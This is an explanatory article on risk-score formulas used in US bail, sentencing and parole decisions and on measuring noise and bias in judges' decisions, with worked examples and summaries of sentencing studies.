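# Algorithms and human judges: inconsistent decisions, formulas as an input, and who should have the final say

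## Bail, sentencing and parole decisions, and the formulas used in them

Criminal courts decide whether to hold a person in custody before trial (bail) and after a conviction (sentencing). Parole boards decide whether to release a prisoner before the sentence ends. All three decisions rest at least partly on a guess about what the person will do next. Since the 1970s or earlier, some American courts have had a formula to help with this guess. The formula is a fixed rule that turns recorded facts, such as age and past convictions, into a number called a risk score. Close to two-thirds of US jurisdictions used such a tool before trial, according to a 2019 survey cited in the *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that advises courts and counties on bail. Almost everywhere, a person still makes the decision. Researchers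 and legislators disagree about how much weight that person should give the score and whether he or she should be free to reject it.

### The three decisions

In August 2018 police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White for drug possession, two traffic violations and a gun charge. The judge set bail at $7,500. White could not pay it and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, uses the case to explain that bail should protect the community from further crime and give the defendant a reason to come back to court. People who have not been convicted can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and those held in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

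The alternative to money bail is release on a promise to return, which some courts call a signature bond. The choice between the two does not fully determine who stays in jail. In Dane County, Wisconsin, some defendants pay cash bail and are released, while others with a signature bond stay in jail because immigration or other authorities have asked the jail to hold them (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*).

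The law sometimes allows bail judges to consider only risk. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in court, describes a much-studied set of bail cases in which the law limited judges to the risk of flight or rearrest. A sentencing judge also considers what punishment the crime deserves and whether the sentence will deter others, so a judge who imprisons a low-risk person for a serious crime has not necessarily misjudged the risk.

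Parole decisions are usually made by a board, and boards differ a good deal. *Parole in Perspective* (Wang, 2025) surveyed the 35 US states where boards still have discretion to release prisoners. The governor is involved in appointing members in 34 of them. State law allows three members in Alabama and 21 in California. Small panels do most of the boards' work, and in Colorado two of the nine members can decide a case. Alabama, Georgia and Texas hold no hearing that the prisoner can attend. Boards consider both risk and what the prisoner has done since the sentence began. Tony Marabella, a former judge who sat on Louisiana's board, told the investigative newsroom ProPublica that he gave most weight to disciplinary records and completed programmes, and also considered the views of victims and the warden.

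### A risk score in practice: the Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is one of the best-known bail tools in the United States. Its nine inputs, which APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists, are:

- age at the current arrest
- whether the current offence is violent (with an addition if the person is 20 or younger)
- a charge already pending at the time of the arrest
- a prior misdemeanor conviction
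- a prior felony conviction
- a prior violent conviction
- a failure to appear in court in the past two years
- an older failure to appear
- a prior sentence to incarceration

Neither race nor gender is an input.

The PSA uses these factors to calculate three scores. It uses four for the failure-to-appear score and seven for the new-arrest score. Both scores run from 1 to 6, and lower scores indicate lower risk. It uses five factors to estimate the risk of a new violent arrest, but the judge sees only whether a "violence flag" is present. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) tells courts to report the three results separately, never combine them into one score, and use software to calculate them.

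The arithmetic is simple, as an older Kentucky table reproduced by McKay and in force from March 2011 to July 2013 shows. It assigns points to the answers to twelve yes-or-no questions. A defendant who already has a case pending (7 points), has missed court before (2), has earlier misdemeanor convictions (2) and has not lived in the area for the past year (2) scores 13, which counts as "moderate risk". One earlier felony conviction adds a point, and 14 is "high risk". Kentucky's judges saw only the category, so a defendant with 13 points looked the same to them as one with 6.

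To turn risk scores into advice for a judge, a county needs a second rule that attaches an action to each score. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* describes this rule as a grid with failure-to-appear scores on one side, new-arrest scores on the other, and a presumptive level of supervision in each cell. Local policymakers draw up the grid, so the same scores can lead to quite different advice in different places. The *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* from the Superior Court of Calaveras County and Calaveras County Probation Department, in California, assigns Level 1, the lightest, to a defendant who scores 4 on both scales. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* assigns a defendant with those scores Level 4 of five, and a violence flag raises that by one level.

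APPR wants detention kept out of the grid because it thinks a judge should consult the grid only after deciding to release a defendant. Its model grids also leave out cash bail. Not every county has followed that advice. In Dane County, a fixed formula combined the three scores with other information, such as the county's resources, to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond.

The grid also has a known gap for people with no criminal history who are charged with a first-degree violent offence. They will score very low, and the grid alone might attach almost no conditions to their release. APPR suggests extra guidance for such charges and expects the judge to consider other facts, including what the lawyers, victims and witnesses say, and whether the defendant has work and a home. It also warns counties to limit the exceptions, because too many would bring back the inconsistent decisions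 the grid was meant to reduce.

Most of these tools resemble Kentucky's table, though public debate often calls them artificial intelligence. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the PSA's weights appear to come from a logistic regression (a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes), with the results rounded to whole numbers. Attempts to reconstruct COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker publishes little about how it works, suggest that it is close to a simple weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one machine-learning system in use, a decision aid at Pennsylvania's parole board. Machine learning may be rare partly because the inputs are only a few facts about age, criminal record and employment, and the evidence that complex models outperform simple ones on such data is mixed.

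### Prediction and decision

In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, *Y* is what happens after release, such as a new arrest, and *X* is the recorded facts (age, charges, criminal history). A formula's prediction, *f*(*X*), depends only on those facts. A judge's prediction, *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), also depends on *U* and *ε*. The term *U* is private information, meaning facts that the judge can see but that never enter the formula, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. The term *ε* covers influences that carry little or no information about *Y*, such as the judge's fatigue. These influences are one source of noise, the unwanted variation in judgments of the same case.

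Much of the argument over human judgment depends on the relative size of *U*, the relevant information that judges have and the formula lacks, and *ε*, the irrelevant influences on their decisions. Judges should do better than the formula if they respond mostly to *U*, and worse if they respond mostly to *ε*. But it is hard for a judge to tell the two apart in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put remorse under *U* and demeanour under *ε*, though a judge infers remorse largely from demeanour. Only data on what defendants later did can show which cues were informative.

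The decision, *D*, is a separate step from the prediction. Two judges who agree that a defendant has a 30% chance of a new arrest can still disagree about whether to release him, because they weigh that risk against the harm of jail differently. In sentencing, judges also consider desert and deterrence. A researcher therefore cannot infer a judge's prediction from the decision alone, a difficulty known as the omitted payoff problem. A formula that predicts better than judges may also improve nothing if judges disregard it.

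### Errors, thresholds and accuracy

A prediction about release can go wrong in two ways. In the bail cases that Ben-Michael and colleagues study, a false positive is a person who gets cash bail but would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond. A false negative is a person who gets a signature bond and is then arrested again.

Which error is more common depends on the threshold, the level of risk at which the system treats a person as dangerous. The Calaveras grid prints a likelihood beside each score: people with a new-arrest score of 1 have a 91% chance of staying arrest-free, those with a 5 have 55%, and those with a 6 have 47%. Suppose a county detained everyone with a 5 or a 6. Of every 100 people at score 5, about 55 would have stayed out of trouble, and all 55 are false positives. Raise the threshold to 6 and those 55 go free, together with about 45 who will be arrested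 again and who are now false negatives. (The percentages are themselves only a starting point for any one county. APPR notes that local rates are unknown until a county has analysed its own cases, as PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) did with 4,570 cases in South Dakota.)

The threshold for detention depends on how bad each mistake is, so no statistic can determine it. Ben-Michael and colleagues set the loss from a false negative (a release that ends in a new arrest) at 1 and allow the loss from a false positive (a needless detention), here called *c*, to differ. If correct decisions carry no loss, detaining a person whose risk is *p* has an expected loss of *c*(1 − *p*) and releasing them has an expected loss of *p*, so detention is better only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a needless detention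 is twice as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest, the threshold is 67%, and on the Calaveras figures not even a score of 6 would justify detention. If a needless detention is only a quarter as bad, the threshold is 20%.

Simple accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a poor way to grade a formula. Where fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a rule that predicts nobody will is right more than 95% of the time. Researchers mostly report the AUC ("area under the curve") instead, which doesn't require choosing a cutoff score. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not, with ties counted as half. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

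Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that pretrial tools score between 0.64 and 0.73. The figures come from *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021), which reviewed 11 studies of six instruments and called the results typically "good to excellent". That description is generous, since the tools put roughly three pairs in ten in the wrong order. Sentencing tools do about as well or a little worse, scoring 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. A formula can also rank people well and still get the level of risk wrong. If it is well calibrated, about 10% of the people it gives a 10% risk should reoffend, but few validation studies report calibration.

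Most studies count arrests or convictions, but many crimes lead to neither, so these counts partly reflect where the police are. Data on missed court dates are more reliable because the court records them itself.

The other weakness is selective labels, which means that nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if free. Suppose two men have identical records, but one threatens a witness in the courtroom. The judge detains him and releases the other, who stays out of trouble. The released man's good conduct is weak evidence of what the detained man would have done, yet a researcher who has only the recorded facts would treat the two cases as the same. The problem may also push judges towards harshness because, as McKay points out, everyone can see when a release ends badly but no one can see when a detention was needless.

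### Four arrangements of authority

McKay uses the economist Alex Albright's spectrum of four arrangements for using scores in these decisions. In the first, the judge gets no score. In the second, the judge gets only a score. In the third, the judge gets a score and a recommendation, and may override the recommendation. In the fourth, the score determines the decision.

A formula's prediction is easy to confuse with the recommendation attached to it, and Kentucky shows the difference. Until June 2011, its judges saw a risk category and drew their own conclusions. In the months just before the change, 90% of cases rated low or moderate, yet judges released only 32% of those defendants without money bail. The legislature then recommended no money bail for low and moderate scores and made no recommendation for high ones. The formula stayed the same, and the recommendation was a policy added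 to it. Albright stresses that many different recommendations can fit identical predictions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, she finds that the recommendation by itself made judges more lenient in marginal cases.

Louisiana state researchers built a risk-rating tool, TIGER, about a decade ago to match prisoners with classes and counselling, and the parole board began to consult it in 2018. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) lists a low-risk rating among the conditions for parole, along with three years free of major disciplinary offences and a unanimous vote of the panel. The score can therefore block a release that every board member would favour, but it cannot grant one. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings when ProPublica reported on the law in April 2025, although not all of them were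 otherwise eligible for parole. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state used scores in this way. ProPublica's *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*, from May 2026, still describes the law as in force.

Two prisoners with similar records and the same moderate TIGER rating were treated differently before and after the change. When Alonzo Allen went before the board in 2021, a member asked him whether the rating might be wrong about him. Allen said it was, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Calvin Alexander, who was 70 and nearly blind, had a hearing set for September 2024. Two months before it, prison officials wrote to tell him he was no longer eligible.

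## What noise is and how it is measured

*Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the law professor Cass Sunstein, defines noise as "unwanted variability in judgments that should ideally be identical", a line Arnold Kling quotes in his review for Econlib. Statisticians have long used the word for random variation, and its use for human decisions owes most to this book. Alonzo Allen and Calvin Alexander, the two Louisiana prisoners with the same risk rating, fared differently because the legislature changed the law between their cases, so that difference is not noise. It would have been noise if the law had stayed the same and the two men had differed only in which board members they faced, or in what sort of day those members were having.

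### What the definition leaves out

The words "should ideally be identical" exclude ordinary differences between cases. A bail judge should treat a man who has missed court six times differently from a man who never has, so a wide spread of outcomes across a court's caseload is not evidence of noise. The words also exclude changes of policy. If a parole board becomes stricter after a new statute, a researcher who pooled its decisions from before and after would mistake the reform for inconsistency. Researchers therefore usually compare people who worked in the same place over the same period, and assume that nobody's views changed during that time.

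Variability must also be unwanted to count as noise. Differences among film reviewers don't qualify, because nobody wants all reviewers to agree. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman says he mainly has in mind an organisation that makes judgments and wants to speak with one voice.

Bias is a different kind of error. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book, illustrates the difference with teams at a shooting range. A biased team's shots land close together but away from the bullseye, so an onlooker can guess where the next one will go. A noisy team's shots land all over the target. Kling gives the example of a lender that turns down too many applicants, which is biased towards rejection. A lender can also approve the right number but pick some of the wrong people.

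Noise is sometimes described as bias. Vasant Dhar, reviewing the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books, gives as an example of bias one judge who grants parole in 5% of cases and another who grants it in 95% of the same cases. Each judge may well be biased, but for a prisoner who could be assigned to either, the difference between them is noise, because the outcome depends on the assignment.

Bias can also be confused with prejudice. The book uses "bias" only in the statistical sense, to mean an average error. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the *Michigan Law Review*, points out that if only some judges are harsher on defendants of colour, their prejudice will show up in the statistics partly as noise. So a low figure for bias does not rule out discrimination in a court, and some of what an analyst counts as noise may be discrimination.

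Noise is visible only when several people judge the same thing, or one person judges it more than once. Bias can, at least in principle, be identified in a single decision, such as when an employer rejects a woman because she is a woman.

### The two equations

Take the error of a judgment to be the judgment minus the correct answer. Bias is the average of the errors. Noise is their standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of an error from that average. The book's "error equation" is then:

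mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The proof is short. Each error is the average error *b* plus a deviation *d*, so its square is *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². Deviations from an average add up to zero, so averaging over all the judgments removes the middle term and leaves *b*², the squared bias, plus the average of *d*², the squared noise. In his conversation with Nesterak, Kahneman calls the equation "completely trivial" but also extremely important, because it gives noise the same weight as bias. A cut in squared noise improves accuracy exactly as much as an equal cut in squared bias.

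A second equation splits up the noise of a whole court or board, which the authors call system noise:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

In *Noise*, a short summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein explain the parts of noise using two judges who sentence the same ten offenders. Judge A may be tougher than Judge B on average, which is level noise. They may also rank the ten differently, which is pattern noise. For example, Judge B, though lenient in general, may be harder than Judge A on repeat offenders or on people who hurt a vulnerable victim. Occasion noise comes from a judge's bad or hurried days. Social Science Space gives the example of a fingerprint analyst who, with only the print to go on, calls it a match one day and inconclusive another.

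The book groups these terms slightly differently. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book to cancer radiotherapy, gives the book's formula as level noise² plus pattern noise², with occasion noise counted inside pattern noise. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, quote the further split of pattern noise into a stable part and an occasion part. The three-part equation above uses "pattern noise" for the stable part alone, but the arithmetic is the same.

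### A worked example

Suppose three judges each sentence the same three offenders, in years:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Case average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Case 2 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Case 3 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Judge's average | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

The case averages rise from 4 to 8 because the judges collectively think case 3 is more serious than case 1. This difference isn't noise, so the sum excludes it.

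The judges' averages are 4, 6 and 8, and the overall average is 6, so the judges deviate from it by −2, 0 and +2. The squares of these deviations are 4, 0 and 4, and their average, 2.67, is the level variance.

Pattern variance measures how far the sentences are from what each judge would have given if the judges differed only in harshness. Judge A's sentences average two years below the case mean, so A would be expected to give 4 years in case 2 and 6 in case 3, but gives 5 in both. Judge B, who is average overall, would be expected to give 6 and 8 but gives 5 and 9. Judge C is exactly two years above the mean in every case. Four of the nine sentences are therefore off by one year, and the pattern variance, which is the mean of the squared differences, is 4/9, or 0.44.

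The total is 3.11, which equals the average of the variances within the three cases (2.67, 2.00 and 4.67). The square root of 3.11, about 1.8 years, is the system noise. The squares of level noise (about 1.6 years) and pattern noise (about 0.7 years) add up to the square of system noise, so system noise is less than their simple sum of 2.3 years.

The calculations so far don't require knowing the correct sentences. Suppose these are 3, 5 and 7 years, each one year below the case average. The bias is then one year, and the mean squared error is 1 + 3.11 = 4.11. Removing the bias would reduce the error to 3.11, while removing the noise would reduce it to 1, even though every sentence would still be a year too long.

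The equation has three terms, but the example gives only two because each judge saw each case only once. Judge B gave case 3 a year more than expected. Perhaps B is always harsher on that offence (pattern noise), or perhaps B read the file after a bad night (occasion noise). With one sentence per judge per case, no statistical method can separate the two. Research on medical training has the same problem. *The Reliability of the Resuscitation Assessment Tool (RAT)*, in which raters scored trainee doctors in simulated emergencies, could not separate the raters' particular reactions to particular trainees from random error. Separating them requires having people judge the same cases again, which is expensive. *Clinical assessment of transthoracic echocardiography skills*, which tested doctors on heart scans, notes that this would have meant repeating the whole test on a second occasion, which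 was not possible.

Occasion noise can also affect the figure for level noise. If Judge C sentenced all three offenders in one afternoon while in a bad mood, part of those two extra years is due to that mood.

### Noise audits

In a noise audit, an organisation takes people whose jobs are interchangeable, such as the judges of one court, and gives them all the same realistic case to judge independently. The question must call for a numerical answer, such as a sentence in months, so that the analyst can measure how far the answers spread. It also helps to ask managers beforehand how much spread they expect. At one insurance company, executives guessed about 10%, and the audit found 55%.

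Doherty and colleagues describe a similar exercise at the US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which fines trucking companies. After a few years of operation, the agency noticed that fines for identical violations differed by region and investigator. In March 2005 it brought together investigators from across the country and had each set fines for a number of cases independently. An audit can also measure occasion noise if some cases appear twice. In a study of faculty pay at Bowling Green State University, Doherty and a co-author had 42 volunteers assign salaries to 175 profiles, 25 of which were repeats. Repeats work only if people don't recognise them. Dhar graded each of his 120 student projects twice and relied on the number of projects to make him forget the first grade.

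Lawyers have long distrusted such exercises, and Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, collects their complaints. A judge who reads a written scenario hears no advocates, writes no opinion and sends nobody to prison. Judges who suspect that the results will support a reform they dislike may refuse to take part. It is hard to say whether these problems raise or lower the measured noise. A thin file gives judges less to disagree about, which should lower it, but a hypothetical case also gives them less reason to be careful. Fischman thinks more credible evidence comes from sentencing councils, in which several judges independently recommend a sentence for a real offender before they discuss it.

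The complaint is weaker for parole boards where the prisoner cannot attend a hearing, such as those in Alabama, Georgia and Texas. An audit based on paper files would resemble their real work fairly closely.

### Random assignment of real cases

Many courts assign cases to judges by lottery. This makes the outcome partly random, but it also creates a natural experiment on judges, as *Randomization in Adjudication* (2009) points out. Over enough cases, chance should give every judge much the same mix of offenders, so a lasting gap between two judges' average sentences must come from the judges. Anderson, Kling and Stith use this design for US federal courts in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, defining disparity as the differences in average prison sentence between judges with comparable caseloads.

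These are real decisions with consequences, so the complaints about audits don't apply. But each case gets only one judge, and averages reveal only level noise. A study of this kind on judges A, B and C would show their averages of 4, 6 and 8 but not the pattern variance.

The gap can be large. Fischman imagines two judges who each find for the plaintiff half the time. Their averages would be the same whether they agreed in every case, disagreed in every case, or both decided by tossing coins. In general, if one judge says yes in a share *p* of cases and the other in a share *q*, the share in which they disagree is at least |*p* − *q*| and at most the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*.

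Fischman uses the voting rates of two US Supreme Court justices to calculate how often they could have disagreed. In the 2000–2009 terms, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. Those rates allow for disagreement in anywhere from 33% of cases (if she joined every liberal vote of his) to 91% (if she joined none). The true figure was 41%, which is known only because the justices vote on the same cases. Trial judges sit alone, so only the possible range can be calculated for them. This makes it hard to tell whether a reform has worked, since the range before it will usually overlap with the range after it.

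One way to narrow the range is to divide the cases into similar groups and compare judges within each group. But cases that look alike in the records may differ in ways the judge could see. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. For each magistrate, they built every small decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions) that predicted the decisions about as well as the best one. The decisions that all of the trees got wrong made up between 2% and 33% of a magistrate's cases and looked arbitrary from the data alone.

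The researchers then read the hearing records and police forms for a sample of these cases. Every case in the sample could be explained by a mistake in the data, a charge outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked. This is the private information discussed in the previous section, and an analyst with only the database would have counted it as noise. The finding doesn't rule out noise altogether, though, because another magistrate might have given the same reason a different weight.

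Studies of real cases also tend to exclude the easy ones. Manchanda and colleagues, for example, left out defendants whom the magistrate had agreed to release without a hearing. The effect may be even stronger in civil disputes. Kellogg Insight's *Is It a Coin Flip or Is It Justice?* (2025) describes a game-theory model by Alvaro Sandroni and Leo Katz in which only the most evenly balanced cases go to trial, so a judge's rulings can look like coin flips even in a healthy legal system. The rate of disagreement among contested cases therefore probably overstates the rate across all cases.

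### Measuring noise without the right answer

Measuring noise requires only comparing judgments with each other, so it can be done without knowing the correct ones. If every correct sentence in the worked example were five years longer, the bias would change but the noise would still be 3.11. This is a great advantage in bail and parole, where a court can measure its noise even when it can't measure its bias because nobody finds out what a detained person would have done if released (the problem of selective labels).

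The disadvantage is that agreement between judges doesn't show that their decisions are right. Fischman imagines a court with two judges who decide every case wrongly and in the same way, so their inconsistency is zero. If a third judge joins them and gets every case right, inconsistency goes up even though the error rate goes down.

Disagreement does limit how well a court can be doing, though. Another of Fischman's imaginary courts has seven judges who say yes in 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 50 and 60% of randomly assigned cases. If every case has one right answer, the number of errors is lowest when the correct rate is the middle judge's, 30%. The seven judges miss that rate by an average of 13 percentage points, so at least 13% of their decisions must be wrong. If instead no judge is ever wrong, the law must allow either answer in at least 50% of cases, the gap between the lowest and highest rates.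 Some mix of the two is possible, but this court cannot have both few wrong decisions and few cases in which the law allows either answer.

### Disagreement over values

Many judges would accept that a lot of cases are open. They might agree on every fact about an offender and still disagree about what punishment is for. Doherty and colleagues raise this objection to the book. Researchers in their field use the term "judgment policy" for what the book calls stable pattern noise. Policy is the consistent part of a person's judgments, which comes from their goals, values and training. Doherty and colleagues think differences of policy are often honest differences of opinion that deserve examination. They fit a statistical model to one person's judgments, and treat the part explained by the facts of the cases as policy and the rest as inconsistency. On this view, much of the 3.11 in the worked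 example might be reasonable disagreement.

The *Michigan Law Review* piece adds that the word "unwanted" leaves out who doesn't want the variation, and asks why the lenient judges should be the noisy ones. That question is not quite fair to the equation, which counts Judge A's two years below the average exactly as much as Judge C's two years above it. It is a better objection to courts that might respond to an audit by pulling every judge towards the average. Doing so would treat the average as the right policy, which nothing in the audit supports.

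Some legal scholars doubt that anyone could remove this kind of variation, or should try. Waldron argues in *Lucky in Your Judge* that luck arising from judges' different moral and legal views is a real moral problem, but that no system of positive law (law made by people) can eliminate it. *Randomization in Adjudication* partly defends assigning cases to judges at random, because this roughly respects the politics of judicial appointments. If voters and governments have put judges with different outlooks on the bench, random assignment gives each outlook its share of the cases.

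Sibony and Sunstein concede that pattern noise reflects people's values, and that we usually celebrate such individuality. But they argue that it becomes a liability where people expect consistency, and that large gaps between judges could violate equal treatment under the law. Mautner's proposed standard for consistency, in *Luck in the Courts*, is that each decision should come as close as possible to what a majority of the system's judges would have decided together.

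The reply is convincing from the defendant's side. Because Judge A and Judge C both hold reasonable views, a legislature or the court as a whole has a reason to choose between them or set a range, rather than leave the choice to a lottery. The appointments argument is also weaker for one prisoner than for a whole caseload. Whoever filled the nine seats on Colorado's parole board may have wanted a balance of views, but two members alone can decide a prisoner's case.

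But the reply doesn't settle whose view should win, and Mautner's standard lets the majority decide. Judges tend to resist any such standard, and Kahneman remarks that they see their own sense of justice as the measuring instrument. This disagreement doesn't extend to occasion noise, because nobody defends a sentence that depends on how the judge slept.

### Squared errors and the people sentenced

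*Signal failure*, a 2021 review in Prospect, objects to the book's mathematics, citing the book's own concessions. The book accepts that the error equation does not apply to "evaluative judgments", because these have no true value to miss. A criminal sentence looks like such a judgment. The book also accepts that errors in opposite directions rarely do equal harm. A company that overestimates how much its lift can carry does far more damage than one that underestimates it. According to the review, the book still recommends averaging everyone's best guess.

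System noise can be measured without a true value, because its equation does not use one. Sentencing has no true value, so the claim that less noise means more accuracy fails there. Less noise still means more equal treatment, and the Prospect reviewer agrees that varied sentencing is unfair. The error equation does apply to predictions in bail and parole, because a released person either is or is not arrested.

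Squaring the errors is a choice, however, and case 2 of the worked example shows why it matters. The correct sentence was 5 years. Judges A and B gave 5, and C gave 8. If all three had given the average of 6, the sum of the squared errors would have fallen from 9 to 3. The total error would have stayed at 3 years, but all three sentences would have been wrong instead of one. Anyone who prefers the uniform sentences has to believe that one three-year error is worse than three one-year errors. That is a moral judgment, though it seems plausible for time in prison.

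Unequal harm from sentences that are too long or too short is less of a problem than the reviewer suggests. Even if a year too many is twice as bad as a year too few, replacing the judges' different sentences with their average cannot increase the total harm. The same is true whenever each further year of error does at least as much harm as the one before. The argument fails when the harm comes all at once, as with a lift that either holds or falls. It also fails for bail, because the decision is yes or no. If a defendant ought to go free and two of three judges would detain him, random assignment gives him a one-in-three chance of release, but he has no chance if all three judges adopt the majority view.

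Dhar raises the simpler case of two people who should each get five years but get three and seven. The average is correct, but both sentences are wrong. This is a good objection to judging a court by its average, and it is the reason for squaring errors. Errors of −2 and +2 give a bias of zero but a mean squared error of 4. Mean squared error still treats the two errors as equally bad, although the person serving three years is unlikely to object and the person serving seven has two years too many regardless of what the other received. Fischman notes that scholars disagree about whether the gap between two such sentences is an injustice in itself or only evidence that one of them was wrong.

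## How much judges differ

*The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) reports how fifty federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont sentenced the same offenders on paper in the spring of 1974. They included all 43 active trial judges of the Second Circuit, the federal court region that covers those states. Judge Marvin Frankel, a leading critic of unguided sentencing, chaired the subcommittee that organised the exercise.

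### Fifty judges and twenty files

Each week for six weeks, the judges received five presentence reports, in which a probation officer describes an offender's crime, record and background. The first twenty came from real cases in the circuit, with names and places altered. Chief probation officers chose cases that a judge would not find unusual. No judge received a file on someone he had sentenced. The table gives the results for five of the twenty cases, leaving out fines and any probation added to a prison term.

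| Offence | Harshest | Sixth harshest | Median | Sixth most lenient | Most lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion or racketeering | 20 years | 15 years | 10 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| Bank robbery | 18 years | 15 years | 10 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Theft from interstate commerce | 7½ years | 5 years | 3 years | 2 years | 4 years' probation |
| Income tax | 3 years | 3 years | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months |
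| Stolen securities | 3 years | 6 months | 3 years' probation | 2 years' probation | 1 year's probation |

In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison. They still disagreed in 12 cases when the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each were left out, so a few extreme judges don't explain the disagreement. Parole would have reduced the differences in prison terms. In the extortion case, the offender would have become eligible for parole after one year under the most lenient sentence and after six years and eight months under the harshest. But parole could not remove the difference when one judge chose prison and another would have chosen probation.

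Geography doesn't explain much of the spread either. The ten judges of the Eastern District of New York gave prison terms of 5, 5, 5, 5, 7, 8, 10, 12, 15 and 15 years in the extortion case. The average is 8.7 years, and two of these judges picked at random would differ by 4.7 years on average. For at least two years, all ten had discussed each sentence in their normal work with two colleagues before passing it, but these discussions evidently had not given them a common approach.

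Of the fifty judges, only two were consistently harsh and only one was consistently lenient. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the judges' sentences in thirteen of the cases from 1 (harshest) to 50. Twenty-nine judges had an average rank within three places of the middle, but 26 of them were among the ten harshest in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in at least one other. Level noise therefore seems to have been small compared with pattern noise and occasion noise. The exercise could not separate those two because no judge saw a file twice.

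The ranks probably exaggerate this somewhat, since in the lighter cases a small change in the sentence can change a judge's rank a lot. In one mail theft case, the median sentence was three years' probation, and a judge who gave two years' probation ranked near the lenient end.

Partridge and Eldridge were more worried that judges would take less care when nobody was really going to prison. A few of the sentences they received were unlawful, which suggests that some judges did. To see how much this mattered, they looked at eight offences that nearly all the judges dealt with regularly, and at the 32 judges who had joined the bench before 1969. These judges could draw on their own past sentences, so carelessness should have had less effect, but they disagreed about as much as the whole group. The judges in the exercise also all read the same reports, which probably reduced disagreement. In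 a real case, the judge depends on one probation officer's account of the offender, and a different officer might have written a quite different report.

The study used ten more files to test whether particular facts caused the disagreement. In two of them, half the judges also saw a recommendation from a fictitious probation officer. Those judges chose the recommended sentence slightly more often than the judges who hadn't seen it, but chance could explain the difference. This is only weak evidence that recommendations don't matter, because the groups were so small that only a gap of around 40 percentage points would have been statistically significant, and because judges may pay more attention to an officer they know.

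### Two later exercises

In *A Survey of Judges' Responses to Simulated Legal Cases* (1977), Austin and Williams gave 47 district court judges in Virginia five short cases of fairly minor crime. The judges mostly agreed on guilt but not on punishment. In a burglary case, their sentences ranged from 30 days in jail and a $100 fine to five years in prison.

*Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) reports the first national survey of this kind. In late 1979, interviewers visited 264 federal judges in their chambers and asked them to sentence sixteen imaginary offenders, each described by seven facts on a card. One was a bank robber aged 18 to 24 with no record, who had followed others' lead in a robbery that took less than $1,000 and seriously injured a victim, and who had pleaded guilty. The researchers varied each fact between two extremes, such as no record and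 a dozen arrests, and balanced the combinations so that they could estimate each fact's effect separately. They attributed any differences in sentences that the facts did not explain to differences among the judges.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use this survey, with results for 208 judges, as their main example of a noise audit. The judges unanimously chose prison in only 3 of the 16 cases. The average sentence was 7.0 years and the system noise was 3.4 years. Level noise and pattern noise, which here includes occasion noise, were each about 2.4 years. Their squares add up to the square of the system noise (5.8 + 5.8 = 11.6, or 3.4²).

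Level noise is thus a bigger part of the total than one would estimate from the Second Circuit ranks. One likely reason is that a calculation in years gives most weight to serious crimes, where a harsh judge can add a decade, while ranks give a case of postal theft the same weight as a bank robbery.

Seven facts give a judge little information, and some judges may have disagreed because they imagined different offenders when reading the same card. Clancy and colleagues reply that earlier research found judges and parole officials using only about five facts, or sets of facts, even when they had more. They still describe their figures as indicators of disagreement rather than precise measures of what happens in court.

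### Asylum decisions

Studies of real decisions don't rely on imaginary offenders, but the judges they compare must have had similar cases. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research centre at Syracuse University, compares federal judges who sit in the same district. TRAC's *Surprising Judge-to-Judge Variations Documented In Federal Sentencing* covers more than 370,000 cases from fiscal years 2007 to 2011 and reports that in many districts, judges' typical sentences for similar cases differed greatly. At the federal courthouse in Washington, judges' average prison sentences differed by 24 months, according to TRAC's *Seeing Justice Done*. Gaps between averages can show only level noise, meaning differences in judges' overall severity, and some of the gap may come from differences in their cases.

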